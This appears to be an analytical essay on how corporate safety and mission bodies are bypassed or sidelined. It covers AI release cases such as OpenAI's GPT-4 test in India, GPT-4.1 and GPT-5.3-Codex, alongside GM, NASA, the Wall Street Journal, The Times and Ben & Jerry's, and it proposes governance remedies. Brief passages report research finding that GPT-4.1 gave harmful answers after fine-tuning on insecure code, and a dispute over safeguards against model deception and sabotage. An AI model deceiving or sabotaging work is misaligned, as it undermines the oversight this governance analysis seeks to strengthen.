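OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, eleven days after the company announced GPT-4 Turbo, and he returned within a week. Murati said she had supported his return because she feared OpenAI would fall apart. OpenAI's main reply was its March 2024 summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they were worried about product safety. That may well be right, but a false statement about whether a model needs a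 safety review would be both a safety problem and a reason to lose trust.

This may have been an honest misunderstanding, since executives do misremember conversations with lawyers. OpenAI could have settled the question easily if it had required anyone who skipped a review on legal advice to attach that advice in writing.

### When is a model "frontier", "experimental" or "autonomous"?

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card, the safety report it normally publishes with a major model. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". A month later, OpenAI added it to ChatGPT and published some of the model's safety test results on a new web page. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, argued that GPT-4.1 offered no new ways for people to interact with it and was less intelligent than o3, which the company had already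 assessed.

This argument is reasonable for dangerous abilities. If OpenAI had made a more capable model safe enough to release, a less capable one should add little risk of that sort. But a less capable model can still behave worse. The researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers more often than the older GPT-4o after both were further trained on the same insecure code.

If "frontier" means close to the best model available, the models it covers also change over time. Each time a company builds a stronger model, more of its other models stop counting as frontier, although they are no less dangerous. A company could avoid this by setting the threshold at a fixed level of capability.

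Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and made it free to the public within days, without publishing a safety report. It said experimental releases were a way to collect feedback before a full launch, and that it had already tested the model for safety. It published a short report in mid-April, which critics found thin, and a longer one later. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a commitment to openness it had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

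In both cases the companies withheld or delayed a public report. That doesn't mean they hid a model from their own safety staff, and outsiders don't know what those staff saw. Still, users get the same model whether the company calls it experimental or finished, so a safety rule should apply as soon as people outside the company can use the model.

OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and a dispute followed over how to read the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" hacking ability under the policy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating also required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released it without them. California's AI safety law requires companies to follow their published policies, so the group accused OpenAI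 of breaking the law.

OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only to a model that combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy (working independently for long periods). Its indirect tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation only as something "some have claimed".

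OpenAI's reading may be correct, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to do harm unsupervised. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous rule, chose the reading that allowed the release, and judged how autonomous the model was. Outsiders could more easily trust that reading if the company had published it before it had a model to release.

### Which remedies would have worked?

Requiring written reasons for a "not safety" label would have helped at GM only if the reasons had to be specific. GM's engineers wrote down why they closed their first inquiry, but their reasons were about cost. On a better form, they would have had to state the fact the label depended on and the event that would prove the label wrong. An engineer might have written, "The driver can still steer, and no safety equipment stops working. Reopen this if a car crashes with the key out of position." Someone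 might then have checked whether the airbags would still work. Even if no one had, a fatal crash in July 2005 should have reopened the case, because the Cobalt's own data showed that its ignition had switched to the "accessory" position and its airbags hadn't inflated.

Written reasons are less useful if the company controls the vocabulary. In a 2008 training presentation, which NHTSA made public in 2014, GM told staff to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". A safety body that reads files written this way needs to be able to speak to the people who wrote them.

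GM already had something like a second signature, which seems an obvious remedy. One of the committees that considered the switch in 2005 included engineers from across the vehicle so that somebody would notice if a problem affected other systems. Three people attended the weekly recall meeting. None of them knew about the airbags, so another signature from the same circle would probably have achieved nothing. GM needed the signature of someone with different information, such as an engineer who investigated crashes. NASA's safety staff had a different weakness, in that they depended on the programme they were supposed to question.

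Sampling would probably have missed the switch in any one year. Suppose a safety team checks 5% of the inquiries that engineers close as "not safety". GM opened six inquiries into the switch over about five years. If the team chose at random each time, its chance of picking at least one of them would be

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%$$

Random checks are still worth doing because they show how often staff get the label wrong. To catch a particular mistake, though, it would be better to send a problem to the safety body automatically when staff open a second inquiry into it. At GM, the problem would have gone to the safety body in May 2005, two months after the first inquiry closed.

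A right for staff to refer decisions to the safety body would have been the most useful remedy at GM. The Cobalt's performance manager already thought the switch might be dangerous, but his colleagues had outvoted him and he needed a way to take the matter further. The right should belong to individuals, and their managers should not be able to withdraw a referral. Some employees would refer trivial matters or use the right to reopen old disputes. A member of the safety team could dismiss most of those in an hour, which is much less work than a recall.

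People must also feel safe using the right. Steven Oakley, who drafted GM's bulletin about the switch, told investigators that he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed the company had forced his predecessor out for doing so. At NASA, Rocha did not send his email, even though nobody had forbidden him to.

GM made several such changes in 2014. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, told Congress that 15 employees named in the Valukas report had left, that GM had appointed a vice-president for vehicle safety and 35 more investigators, and that a "Speak Up For Safety" programme now recognised staff who reported problems. At the same hearing, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014), Representative Diana DeGette counted 44 GM recalls that year, covering more than 20 million vehicles. Some of those recalls may have been overcautious,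 since GM was under enormous public pressure. But they included another 3.3 million cars with ignition switch and engine shut-off problems, which suggests that GM had also misclassified defects in cars other than the Cobalt.

These remedies will do little if the person who raises a concern must also prove it. In 2013, NHTSA complained that GM tended to focus on proving that a problem was not a safety defect, and NASA's engineers had to show that the foam was dangerous before they could get the pictures that might have shown it. An AI company could reverse this by treating a disputed decision as a safety decision until the safety committee rules otherwise. A referral to the committee would need to pause the release automatically for a few days, because the committee can do little about a model that customers are already using.

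## How is a safety body bypassed when nobody disputes the label?

In a bypass, unlike a reclassification, everyone agrees that the decision belongs to the safety body, but managers go ahead without asking it, ask too late, or withhold information it needs to judge the matter.

Suppose a safety committee must approve every new model. Managers could release a model and tell the committee afterwards. They could tell the committee before the release, but only after announcing a date and signing up customers. They could ask for approval early but leave out the test result that would worry the members. Or they could hand over every result two days before the launch, to members who have other jobs and no staff.

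Late notice can get a release past a safety body even when its members are sensible and brave. Suppose they expect a release to bring the public benefits worth 10 and harm worth 12, so they would refuse it. But the managers have already signed contracts to supply the model to hospitals, which have rebuilt their systems around it, and cancelling would do patients harm worth 5. Refusing now would avoid a net harm of 2 but cause a harm of 5, so the members ought to approve a release they should have refused if asked before the managers signed the contracts. A duty only to the mission would stop them counting the company's lost sales, but not the harm to patients.

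### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI had evaluated the model. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024 after the company disbanded her team, described the test at the trial. TechCrunch reported that she didn't think this model posed a huge risk, but she said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

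Her concern about precedent is a good one. The review was how the companies were supposed to find out whether GPT-4 was dangerous, so Microsoft could not yet rely on its result. Skipping one review without harm would also make the next easier to skip, just as foam strikes that caused no disaster made later ones easier for NASA to accept.

Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, may have skipped the review. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The investigation reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. If this is right, the board failed because Microsoft already had the model and could run it without OpenAI's help. Altman reportedly didn't tell OpenAI's directors about the test, though Windows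 Central reports that the company's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026). But the suit was about OpenAI's move away from its original form, so the verdict doesn't settle who was to blame for the India test.

### ChatGPT's launch

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nobody had told the board in advance, according to Helen Toner, who was a director at the time. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said on a podcast in May 2024 (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by then, replied that OpenAI was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues" and referred to WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal. That review found a loss of trust, which is compatible with Toner's account.

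OpenAI's managers launched ChatGPT quietly, as a model that "interacts in a conversational way", and may have thought it too small to mention to the board. It also isn't clear that any rule required them to tell the board first. But the nonprofit's board was responsible for everything OpenAI did at the time.

Toner also complained more broadly that whenever the directors raised a concern, Altman had an "innocuous-sounding explanation". After years of this, she said, the four who dismissed him could no longer believe what he told them. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked about her claims. Each explanation may have been true, but the directors had trouble checking because they depended on Altman for information while they were supposed to oversee him. Even their strongest power, dismissing him, failed once employees threatened to quit. A much smaller right, such as access to the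 release calendar, would have helped them more in November 2022.

A safety body can be bypassed by giving it too little time, as well as too little information. In spring 2024, some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressure to rush a new set of tests on GPT-4o so that the company could launch the model in May, according to three people who spoke anonymously to reporters. The company had invited employees to a party for the model before the testing began, the Sun Journal reported. Staff can feel rushed and still do adequate tests, so this doesn't show that the model was unsafe. But a short deadline would be even harder for the SSC's part-time directors, who have no known staff of their own, than for these full-time specialists.

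### The Wall Street Journal's special committee

Some newspapers divide power in a similar way, with an owner who runs the business and a separate body that protects the editors. In 2007, Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation agreed to buy Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal. Some members of the Bancroft family, which controlled Dow Jones, feared that Murdoch would use the paper to advance his own interests, so the family made the sale conditional on a special committee of five outsiders.

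The committee had strong formal powers. News Corporation's *Agreement* with Dow Jones and the committee required the company to get the committee's approval before appointing or removing the Journal's managing editor. The company also couldn't avoid this rule by forcing an editor out through cuts to pay or duties. The committee could meet at 24 hours' notice, see company records, question staff, hire investigators at the company's expense, and publish its findings in the Journal. Its decisions were "final and binding", and it could ask a court to enforce them.

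In February 2008, Marcus Brauchli, the Journal's managing editor, told the committee that he had no problems to report. In April, two News Corporation appointees, Journal publisher Robert Thomson and Dow Jones chief executive Leslie Hinton, met him and suggested that it might be better to have their own person running the paper. Brauchli resigned about ten days later, according to Talking Biz News. Murdoch telephoned the committee's members on 21 April, and Dow Jones announced the resignation the next day.

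The committee complained that telling it about Brauchli's resignation only afterwards "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement". Columbia Journalism Review's *WSJ committee Must Prove Its Mettle* (2008) records that the committee saw no practical way to "unresign" him. NBC News' *Wall St. Journal editor's resignation questioned* reports that it admitted it had no authority to block a resignation. Brauchli said he hadn't thought he needed to report a voluntary departure.

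Calling Brauchli's exit a resignation partly reclassified it, because the agreement covered removals but had no procedure for resignations. The choice of his successor is a clearer case of bypass. Nobody disputed that the committee had to approve the next editor, but by the time it could vote, the post was empty and the candidate was Thomson, who had helped to push Brauchli out. In May, the committee approved Thomson as an "excellent choice" but called the process "unacceptable", and Hinton apologised, according to WARC. Thomas Bray, who chaired the committee, acknowledged that having to approve a decision already made "did trouble us", but he weighed that against Thomson's long record as an editor, in an exchange that Poynter (2011) reprinted.

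Columbia Journalism Review's *The WSJ's Little Committee That Failed…* (2008) argued that the committee gave up too easily. On this view, News Corporation had changed Brauchli's job so much that the change needed approval whether or not he objected, because the committee's duty was to the newspaper and its readers. The wording partly supports that argument because it covers changes that "could" force an editor out. But a court was unlikely to reinstate Brauchli, so the committee's best chance was to delay Thomson's appointment, which it chose not to do.

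Replacing an editor doesn't necessarily corrupt a newspaper, and the owner may have had a decent reason for replacing Brauchli. He told the members that his departure had nothing to do with editorial integrity, and wrote that the new managers had imposed no political or business views on the paper's coverage.

Still, the agreement had a weakness that would have mattered with a worse owner. The committee got its access to records through the managing editor's office and settled disputes that editors brought to it, so it depended heavily on the editor to report problems. An editor negotiating his own exit has good reason to keep quiet. Brauchli later became a consultant to News Corporation. Columbia Journalism Review's *WSJ's Committee of the Absurd* (2008) described the committee as "waiting for a complaint that will never come". A safety committee would be in the same position if it relied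 on warnings from a head of safety whom the company was paying to leave.

### Harold Evans and The Times

The Bancrofts could study a precedent for the proposed committee. International Business Times' *Dow Jones pact gives group power to OK editors* reported in 2007 that the committee resembled one Murdoch had accepted in London, which critics already said had failed.

Murdoch bought The Times and The Sunday Times in 1981. The company's new articles provided for at least six "independent national directors", and a majority of them had to agree before the company could appoint or dismiss either editor. The directors also had the final say in disputes between editors and the owner, according to the *First Report* of the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications. The Leveson Inquiry's *Media Policy*, part of a judge's report on the British press, explains that anyone who knowingly took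 part in breaking the conditions of the sale could go to prison for up to two years.

In March 1982, Murdoch asked Harold Evans, the editor of The Times, to resign. Evans insisted for several days that he was still the editor. Lord Robens, an independent director, told reporters, "We cannot move until somebody presses the button," as quoted in The Press' *'Times' editor seeks directors meeting* (1982). Evans then resigned, with a reported payment of about $450,000, according to Time's *Evans is out in London*. The directors therefore had no dismissal to vote on. They still had to approve his successor, but The Times had already named one, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Editor leaves 'The Times'*.

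Evans could have appealed to the directors himself. According to The Spectator (1983), he had a case and met Robens at a London club, but he never appealed. Andrew Neil, who edited The Sunday Times from 1983 to 1994, gave a likely reason in the Select Committee on Communications' *Minutes of Evidence* (2008). He said that once an editor and an owner have fallen out, "your position is untenable over time", however supportive the directors are. Neil himself received a large cheque when he left. He also recalled that the directors had once asked Murdoch to dismiss him over an accurate story about the Queen and Margaret Thatcher, until one of them objected that their job was to protect the editor.

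Evans's friends blamed politics for his departure, while Murdoch's aides said he had divided the staff and overspent. *Sir Harold Evans* (Ponsford, 2012) reports that thirty years later Murdoch testified that he had sacked Evans and had never tried to influence the paper's editorial line, and that Evans contradicted him. If Murdoch did sack Evans, the decision needed the directors' consent.

In January 2013, the directors did refuse to approve John Witherow as editor of The Times, so the company gave him the job as "acting" editor instead, Ponsford (2013) reported.

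### What it costs to close each route

A charter can make an action legally void unless the safety body has approved it. News Corporation's agreement voided attempts to transfer the agreement itself without consent, but not changes of editor. Voiding works well for appointments and contracts, provided the rule also covers "acting" appointments, but it can't bring back an editor who has left or undo a test on the public. For AI models, a technical lock would be better. Servers would need a code from the committee before they could run a new model for customers, and partners such as Microsoft would have to install the same lock.

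Voiding a contract that the committee didn't approve can also hurt outsiders, since a customer could lose the contract because of a quarrel inside the company that sold it. That risk is useful in one way, because a careful customer would ask for proof of the committee's approval before signing. A lock could delay an urgent repair while someone tries to reach the committee.

A notice period helps only if it starts before anyone makes commitments. Two weeks' notice of Brauchli's formal resignation would have reached the committee after he had already discussed the deal with his bosses. Two days' notice of the first approach to him would have been better, because the committee could meet within 24 hours and ask him about it. For a new model, the notice should come before the company announces a launch date or promises the model to customers. Much of the notice period could then overlap with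 testing, so it need not delay the launch much. But more people would know the company's plans, and some might leak them.

Emergencies need an exception. If criminals are exploiting a flaw in a model, staff should be able to withdraw it or restrict its use at once and tell the committee the next day. A repair that involves releasing a new model is riskier, so the company might allow it for seven days and require the committee's approval to continue.

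Managers could abuse an exception for urgent cases, and the 1981 sale of The Times shows how hard it is to tell when they have. A newspaper merger of that size normally went to Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission, but the minister could skip this step if a paper was losing money and the case was urgent. The seller, Thomson, had announced it would close the papers in March unless it found a buyer. The minister, John Biffen, told the buyer, Rupert Murdoch, that he favoured an investigation, which he thought would take about eight weeks. Thomson refused to move its deadline, and Biffen approved the sale the next day. One member of Parliament called the deadline a "phoney pistol". The Leveson Inquiry found that Thomson had real commercial reasons for the deadline, including heavy losses and trouble with the unions.

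A safety charter could exclude deadlines that the company sets itself from its definition of an emergency. The company would sometimes lose a deal that it could only have made quickly, but without this rule managers could create an emergency by choosing a launch date.

The Journal's committee had the right to access staff and records, but this did little for it because it had no reason to use that right until Murdoch called. A safety body needs to receive some information without asking for it, such as the release calendar, plans for tests on the public, and notice when a senior safety employee starts negotiating an exit. It should also be able to talk to employees without going through their managers. But managers who know the body reads their messages may move awkward conversations to the phone, which would leave a worse record for everybody.

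Part-time members won't have time to read all this, so they need staff to do it. The Journal's five members each received $100,000 a year and could hire advisers for particular tasks, but they relied on the managing editor's office for administrative help unless they made other arrangements. Ten full-time specialists at $500,000 each would cost an AI company $5 million a year, which a large one could easily afford. Friction may be a bigger problem than money, because independent staff would repeat some of the company's tests and argue with its engineers about the results.

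Public reporting is the only remedy that the Journal's committee clearly used, and it led to an apology but not a change of editor. A report published after a decision can still make managers more careful next time, especially if it must list every action they took without approval. It can also expose trade secrets or security flaws, so a safety body might publish the number of such actions every quarter and hold back the details for six months. Even then, it could report only the cases it had found. Most of the public account of the India test comes from journalists and from witnesses at a trial held about four years later.

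## What happened when Ben & Jerry's and its owner disputed whose decision it was?

The Wall Street Journal's committee could have asked a court to enforce its rights when News Corporation pushed out the editor, but it didn't try. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice-cream company, took their owner to court twice. Their case is probably the closest there has been to a full legal test of split governance. A public contract puts a board in charge of the social mission and the owner in charge of the business, and both sides have argued in detail about which decisions belong to whom. In August 2026, a federal judge dismissed most of the second lawsuit because the directors had no right to bring it, so he didn't rule on who was entitled to make the disputed decisions.

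### What the 2000 agreement gives to each side

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and ran political campaigns alongside the business. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted unusual limits on its control. Most of them are in Section 6.14 of the *Agreement and Plan of Merger* (2000) between Ben & Jerry's and Conopco, Unilever's American subsidiary.

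The agreement set up a board of eleven. The owner fills one seat and appoints the chief executive, who has another. Seven seats belong to independent directors, who choose their own successors, and an outside firm fills the remaining two. The owner must elect the independent directors' nominees, and it may remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors ask in writing. Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, said this board would be permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." He is quoted in *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief that Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charitable foundation, filed jointly with the directors.

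Section 6.14 divides the main decisions as follows:

| Clause | Subject | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| (c) | Appointing, paying and removing the chief executive | The owner, after consulting a committee of the board in good faith |
| (d) | The annual business plan | The owner, if it and the board cannot agree |
| (e) | The social mission | The board has "primary responsibility" |
| (f) | The integrity of the brand | The board has "primary responsibility" and can block four kinds of action |
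| (j) | Finance, operations and everything not given to the board | The owner has "primary responsibility" |

The four kinds of action are introducing new products, changing product standards, approving marketing content, and licensing or otherwise using the trademark. The board can block any of these if a majority "reasonably determines" that it conflicts with the essential integrity of the brand. The drafters defined authority over the mission by subject matter and authority over the brand by a list of actions, and they covered everything else with a residual clause.

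A decision can easily concern both the mission and operations, and then the board and the owner both have primary responsibility for it. Two clauses favour the board: clause (d) makes the business plan subject to the board's powers over the mission and the brand, and clause (i) forbids the owner from stopping the company from meeting its obligations under Section 6.14. But the section gives nobody the final say on the scope of each side's responsibility.

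The chief executive usually decides first. Clause (b) lets him run the company without asking anyone, as long as he stays within a delegation of authority that the board may not challenge. He also owes his job to the owner. The board's listed powers over the brand are powers to block, so it can stop an advertisement under clause (f) but cannot use that clause to publish one.

The arrangement lasted about twenty years before a dispute over it reached a court. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief, the directors resisted cheaper ingredients and prevented the closure of a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. Ingredients fall under the board's power over product standards. Closing a factory looks like an operational matter on almost any reading, so the owner may sometimes have deferred to the board when it didn't have to.

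### Was leaving the West Bank a mission decision?

In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. The board had voted for this, and according to the directors, Unilever supported the decision at first. But the company's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, wanted to keep supplying the settlements, and several American states began to sell their investments in Unilever. In June 2022, Unilever sold the Israeli business to Zinger without the board's consent, which allowed him to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

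The directors saw both decisions as matters of social mission. The mission statement attached to the merger agreement commits the company to eliminating injustice in "local, national and international communities" and to supporting non-violent ways of achieving peace. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief, a separate licence agreement also required the board's consent before anyone launched the products in a country engaged in significant human rights abuses. The owner could reply that clause (e) protects the company's "historical" mission, and that the mission statement focuses on children, families and the environment. But the clause lets the mission evolve, and concern for human rights abroad is fairly close to the original text.

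The directors had another argument in clause (f), which covers "licensing or other use" of the trademark. Selling the right to use the brand in a disputed territory fits those words well. But the clause lets the board prevent an action "by the CEO", and Unilever, not the CEO, made the deal with Zinger. Read literally, the clause would let the owner avoid any veto by signing the papers itself. Clause (i) suggests that the drafters did not intend that, though it doesn't settle the point.

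Unilever called the sale a financial and operational decision, which clause (j) reserves for the owner. That description was also reasonable, because Unilever was selling a business, choosing who would run it, and ending a dispute that was driving investors away.

If a court classified each decision by its main purpose, as the EU's court did with the Armenia agreement, the board and the owner might both win. Stopping sales was meant to avoid profiting from an occupation, which sounds like a mission decision, while the transfer was meant to end a commercial dispute, which sounds like a business decision. The board would then have had the power to stop sales in the settlements, but the owner could have resumed them.

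A federal judge touched on the issue in another case, brought by investors who said Unilever had not told them about the boycott promptly. The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott* reports that the judge dismissed the claim and found that Unilever had kept operational control over the boycott. This supports the owner's reading, but the case was about what Unilever had to disclose, and the independent directors weren't there to argue for their own reading.

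### A settlement that left the boundary where it was

The directors sued in July 2022, on behalf of themselves and Ben & Jerry's, and asked the court to freeze the transfer while the case continued. In August, Judge Andrew Carter refused because they had not shown that the transfer would cause irreparable harm. He required evidence of that harm even though the two companies had agreed, in Section 9.10 of the merger agreement, that a breach would cause irreparable damage and that the injured side was entitled to an injunction.

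The refusal probably weakened the directors' position, because the new owner could keep selling ice cream while the case continued. The directors settled in December 2022, and the sale to Zinger stood.

In return, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. An amendment added $2 million a year for at least ten years for Canaan Fair Trade, which buys almonds from Palestinian farmers. Unilever also agreed to "respect" and "acknowledge" the board's responsibility for the mission and the brand. Decisions "implicating" either one would require the board's approval.

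That last promise was broader than the four vetoes in the merger agreement. But the settlement terms that the directors quote don't name anyone to judge whether a decision implicates the mission. If the owner considered the next disputed decision operational, it could still go ahead without asking.

### Who speaks for the company?

In November 2024, the directors sued Unilever again, this time over public statements. The *First Amended Complaint* listed Ben & Jerry's itself as the first plaintiff, ahead of the directors, although Unilever owned the company.

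The directors say they and the company's managers proposed a statement in December 2023 calling for a permanent ceasefire in Gaza. Unilever blocked it and threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members, then blocked three more statements about Gaza within six months. In January 2025, the head of Unilever's ice-cream business, Peter ter Kulve, allegedly barred a post for Inauguration Day about the minimum wage, healthcare, abortion and climate change because it mentioned Donald Trump.

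Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's. It argued that the statements were partisan, while the merger agreement describes the mission as "nonpartisan". The directors answered that the company had criticised governments of both parties for four decades. Ben & Jerry's launched a flavour called Pecan Resist in 2018, while Unilever owned it, to oppose Trump's policies.

The ceasefire statement is easier to classify than the Inauguration Day post, because the mission statement mentions peace and a ceasefire favours no American party. Classifying the post depends on whether "nonpartisan" means that the company must not campaign for a party or that it must not single out a politician. The 2018 flavour suggests that Unilever had once accepted the first meaning. Unilever's chief executive, Hein Schumacher, had also spoken as though statements were up to Ben & Jerry's board. Asked about Gaza in February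 2024, he said that the company had an independent board and "sometimes they give their views" (Fortune, 2024).

But the board's veto alone could not get the statements published. Clause (f) lets the board block a post if it counts as marketing. To make the company publish one, the directors had to rely on their general responsibility for the mission, or on the 2022 settlement, which they say confirmed their authority over public statements about the mission.

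They also depended on the chief executive, Dave Stever, who had worked for Ben & Jerry's for more than thirty years. The directors allege that ter Kulve told him in February 2024 to fix the board, adding, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." In Stever's annual review, Unilever criticised him for giving in to the board's demands. On 3 March 2025, Unilever told the directors that it intended to replace him and gave them four days to respond. Law360's *Ben & Jerry's Homemade, Inc. v. Unilever PLC. et al* records that the directors asked the court later that month to add his removal to the case.

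Unilever maintained that it had tried to consult the directors and that Stever resigned voluntarily. Clause (c) gives the board a right to be consulted but no veto, so Unilever could have replaced him lawfully after consulting the directors more fully. This was a serious gap for the board because the chief executive decides day to day what to publish and what to refer to the directors, and an owner who can replace him can change those decisions without changing the board's written powers.

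### New rules about who may be a director

In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, with ter Kulve as chief executive. According to the directors, Magnum had told investors that the governance of Ben & Jerry's "will not change as a result of the Demerger". Within about ten days, Magnum adopted new rules on who could sit on the board.

One rule limited directors to nine years, including years already served. Mittal had to leave at once, and fellow directors Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson had to leave by the end of the year. The other independent directors had to sign a new code of conduct, which the directors said would give Magnum control over their personal phones and social media. By 23 January 2026, six of the eight board members had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben &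 Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

The merger agreement seems to forbid this, since the owner may not remove an independent director without a written request from a majority of the independent directors. Magnum replied that it hadn't removed anybody, and that it had lawfully amended the company's by-laws and the directors no longer qualified. It also argued that the directors had given up their right to object by accepting earlier amendments in 2022. The directors said this amounted to removal, and cited an 1879 New York judgment that a change of by-laws cannot take away a contractual right.

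The text of the agreement better supports the directors on this point. It sets one-year terms but doesn't limit how many a director may serve. It bars "ineligible" directors, defined as people on the board in April 2000 who opposed the sale through acts such as refusing to sell their shares or publicly disparaging the deal. It also requires the owner to elect whomever the independent directors nominate, which weakens the argument Magnum could make that refusing to re-elect someone is different from removing them. The independent directors had nominated Chris Miller, who used to run the company's social-mission work. According to the directors, ter Kulve welcomed his appointment as "excellent news", and days later Magnum rejected him under by-laws adopted after his appointment.

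Magnum had some legitimate concerns about a board that chose its own members. Independent directors could stay for decades, and only their own colleagues could ask for their removal, even if they mistreated staff. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". She had already sued Magnum and Unilever for defamation, claiming they were discrediting her for supporting Palestinian rights. The directors argue that if Magnum believed the accusations, it should have taken the evidence to Mittal's colleagues and let them vote.

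Magnum told Fortune (2026) that it was "nonsensical" to suggest it had dismantled the board. But a retroactive time limit was a poor way to deal with misconduct, since it removed long-serving directors whether or not they had done anything wrong. A limit that counted only future service would not have forced anyone out before December 2034.

The new rules also meant that Magnum could end the dispute about scope by changing who sat on the board, without rewriting the clauses on the mission or persuading a court to accept its reading of them. Clauses (e) and (f) still leave the mission and the brand to the board, but if new directors decide that a statement about Gaza isn't part of the mission, the board and the owner no longer disagree.

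### The ruling of August 2026

On 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the second lawsuit and part of an eighth. He held that the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He also made Magnum the main defendant in place of Unilever.

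The directors had argued that only the owner, the chief executive whom the owner appoints, or the board could enforce the agreement for Ben & Jerry's. Since the owner was accused of breaking the agreement, the first two would in effect have to sue their own side. The directors said this made their authority illusory. They also pointed out that Unilever had first claimed that it alone could sue in the company's name, and had added the chief executive to that claim after Stever left.

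Castel accepted part of this. He wrote that the clauses giving the board authority were "in tension" with those restricting the directors' power to sue. But he found that the agreement had "outlined exhaustively" what the board could do, and that this did not include suing on the company's behalf, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026).

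Section 9.07 of the merger agreement makes his reading hard to fault. It lists the promises that people other than the two companies may enforce. Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman can jointly enforce promises about jobs, staff benefits and a fund for socially minded suppliers, and the owner must pay their reasonable legal fees. The foundation can enforce an initial donation of at least $5 million. Directors can enforce the rules on appointing and removing directors. The list omits the clauses on the mission and the brand, although the drafters considered outside enforcement carefully enough to provide for legal fees.

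The omission may have been a concession to Unilever, which had good reason not to buy a company whose board could keep suing it. Or the directors' lawyers may have assumed that the board could always act in the company's name. That would be true in most companies, but this agreement gave the board authority over only certain subjects and left everything else to the owner. Deciding to sue was not one of the board's subjects, so the clause leaving the rest to the owner may have helped defeat the board's claims about the mission.

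Part of the case survived. The directors may challenge the new eligibility rules and may sue in their own names over money due under the 2022 settlement, which they signed as parties. They say Unilever still owes $2.5 million for the human rights groups and $2 million for the almond farmers.

The judge ruled that the directors could not bring their claims even if everything they alleged was true. He therefore did not decide whether the Gaza statements belonged to the social mission, whether the owner could forbid the company to name a president, or whether Unilever had consulted the board in good faith about Stever. No court has decided the West Bank dispute between the board and the owner either, because the first lawsuit ended in a settlement. Magnum welcomed the ruling as a finding that the former directors "had no right to sue", which is accurate, but the ruling did not establish that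 the owner was entitled to block the statements.

If the former directors win their remaining challenge, a court might restore some of them to the board. Even then, they couldn't sue on the company's behalf if the owner blocked another statement.

### What a right to sue is worth

Suppose an owner gains 10 by overriding a board and would lose 30 if a court ruled against it. If the board can sue and has an even chance of winning, the owner's expected loss is 15, so it should give way. If the board has the same powers but only one chance in four of being allowed to sue, the expected loss falls to 3.75 and the owner does better by overriding the board.

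Before August 2026, it was unclear whether the Ben & Jerry's directors had a right to sue on the company's behalf. That uncertainty probably gave them bargaining power, and it may have helped them obtain promises in 2022 of $25 million for causes they supported. A future board will have less bargaining power, but it can still embarrass the owner in public, which may matter because the brand is marketed partly on its principles.

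The foundation has lost its funding as well as bargaining power. Under clause (h), the company must keep funding charitable work after the first ten years unless the foundation's activities cease to be "reasonably acceptable" to the owner. Unilever audited the foundation for the first time in 2025, during the lawsuit, and the two sides dispute whether the audit found problems. Magnum then cut off the money. The word "reasonably" should allow someone to challenge that decision, but the foundation may not sue on the company's behalf. In July 2026, the foundation announced that it would close by the end of the year.

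A charter could prevent much of this by stating that the mission-bound body may sue in its own name to enforce its powers, using lawyers it chooses and the company pays for. The company would then sometimes pay for both sides of a pointless dispute, but a yearly cap on legal costs, or a rule that two-thirds of the members must vote to sue, would limit the waste. The charter should also require the owner to briefly leave things as they are while the body applies to a court. In 2022, the directors of Ben & Jerry's asked a court for a freeze after Unilever had already made its deal.

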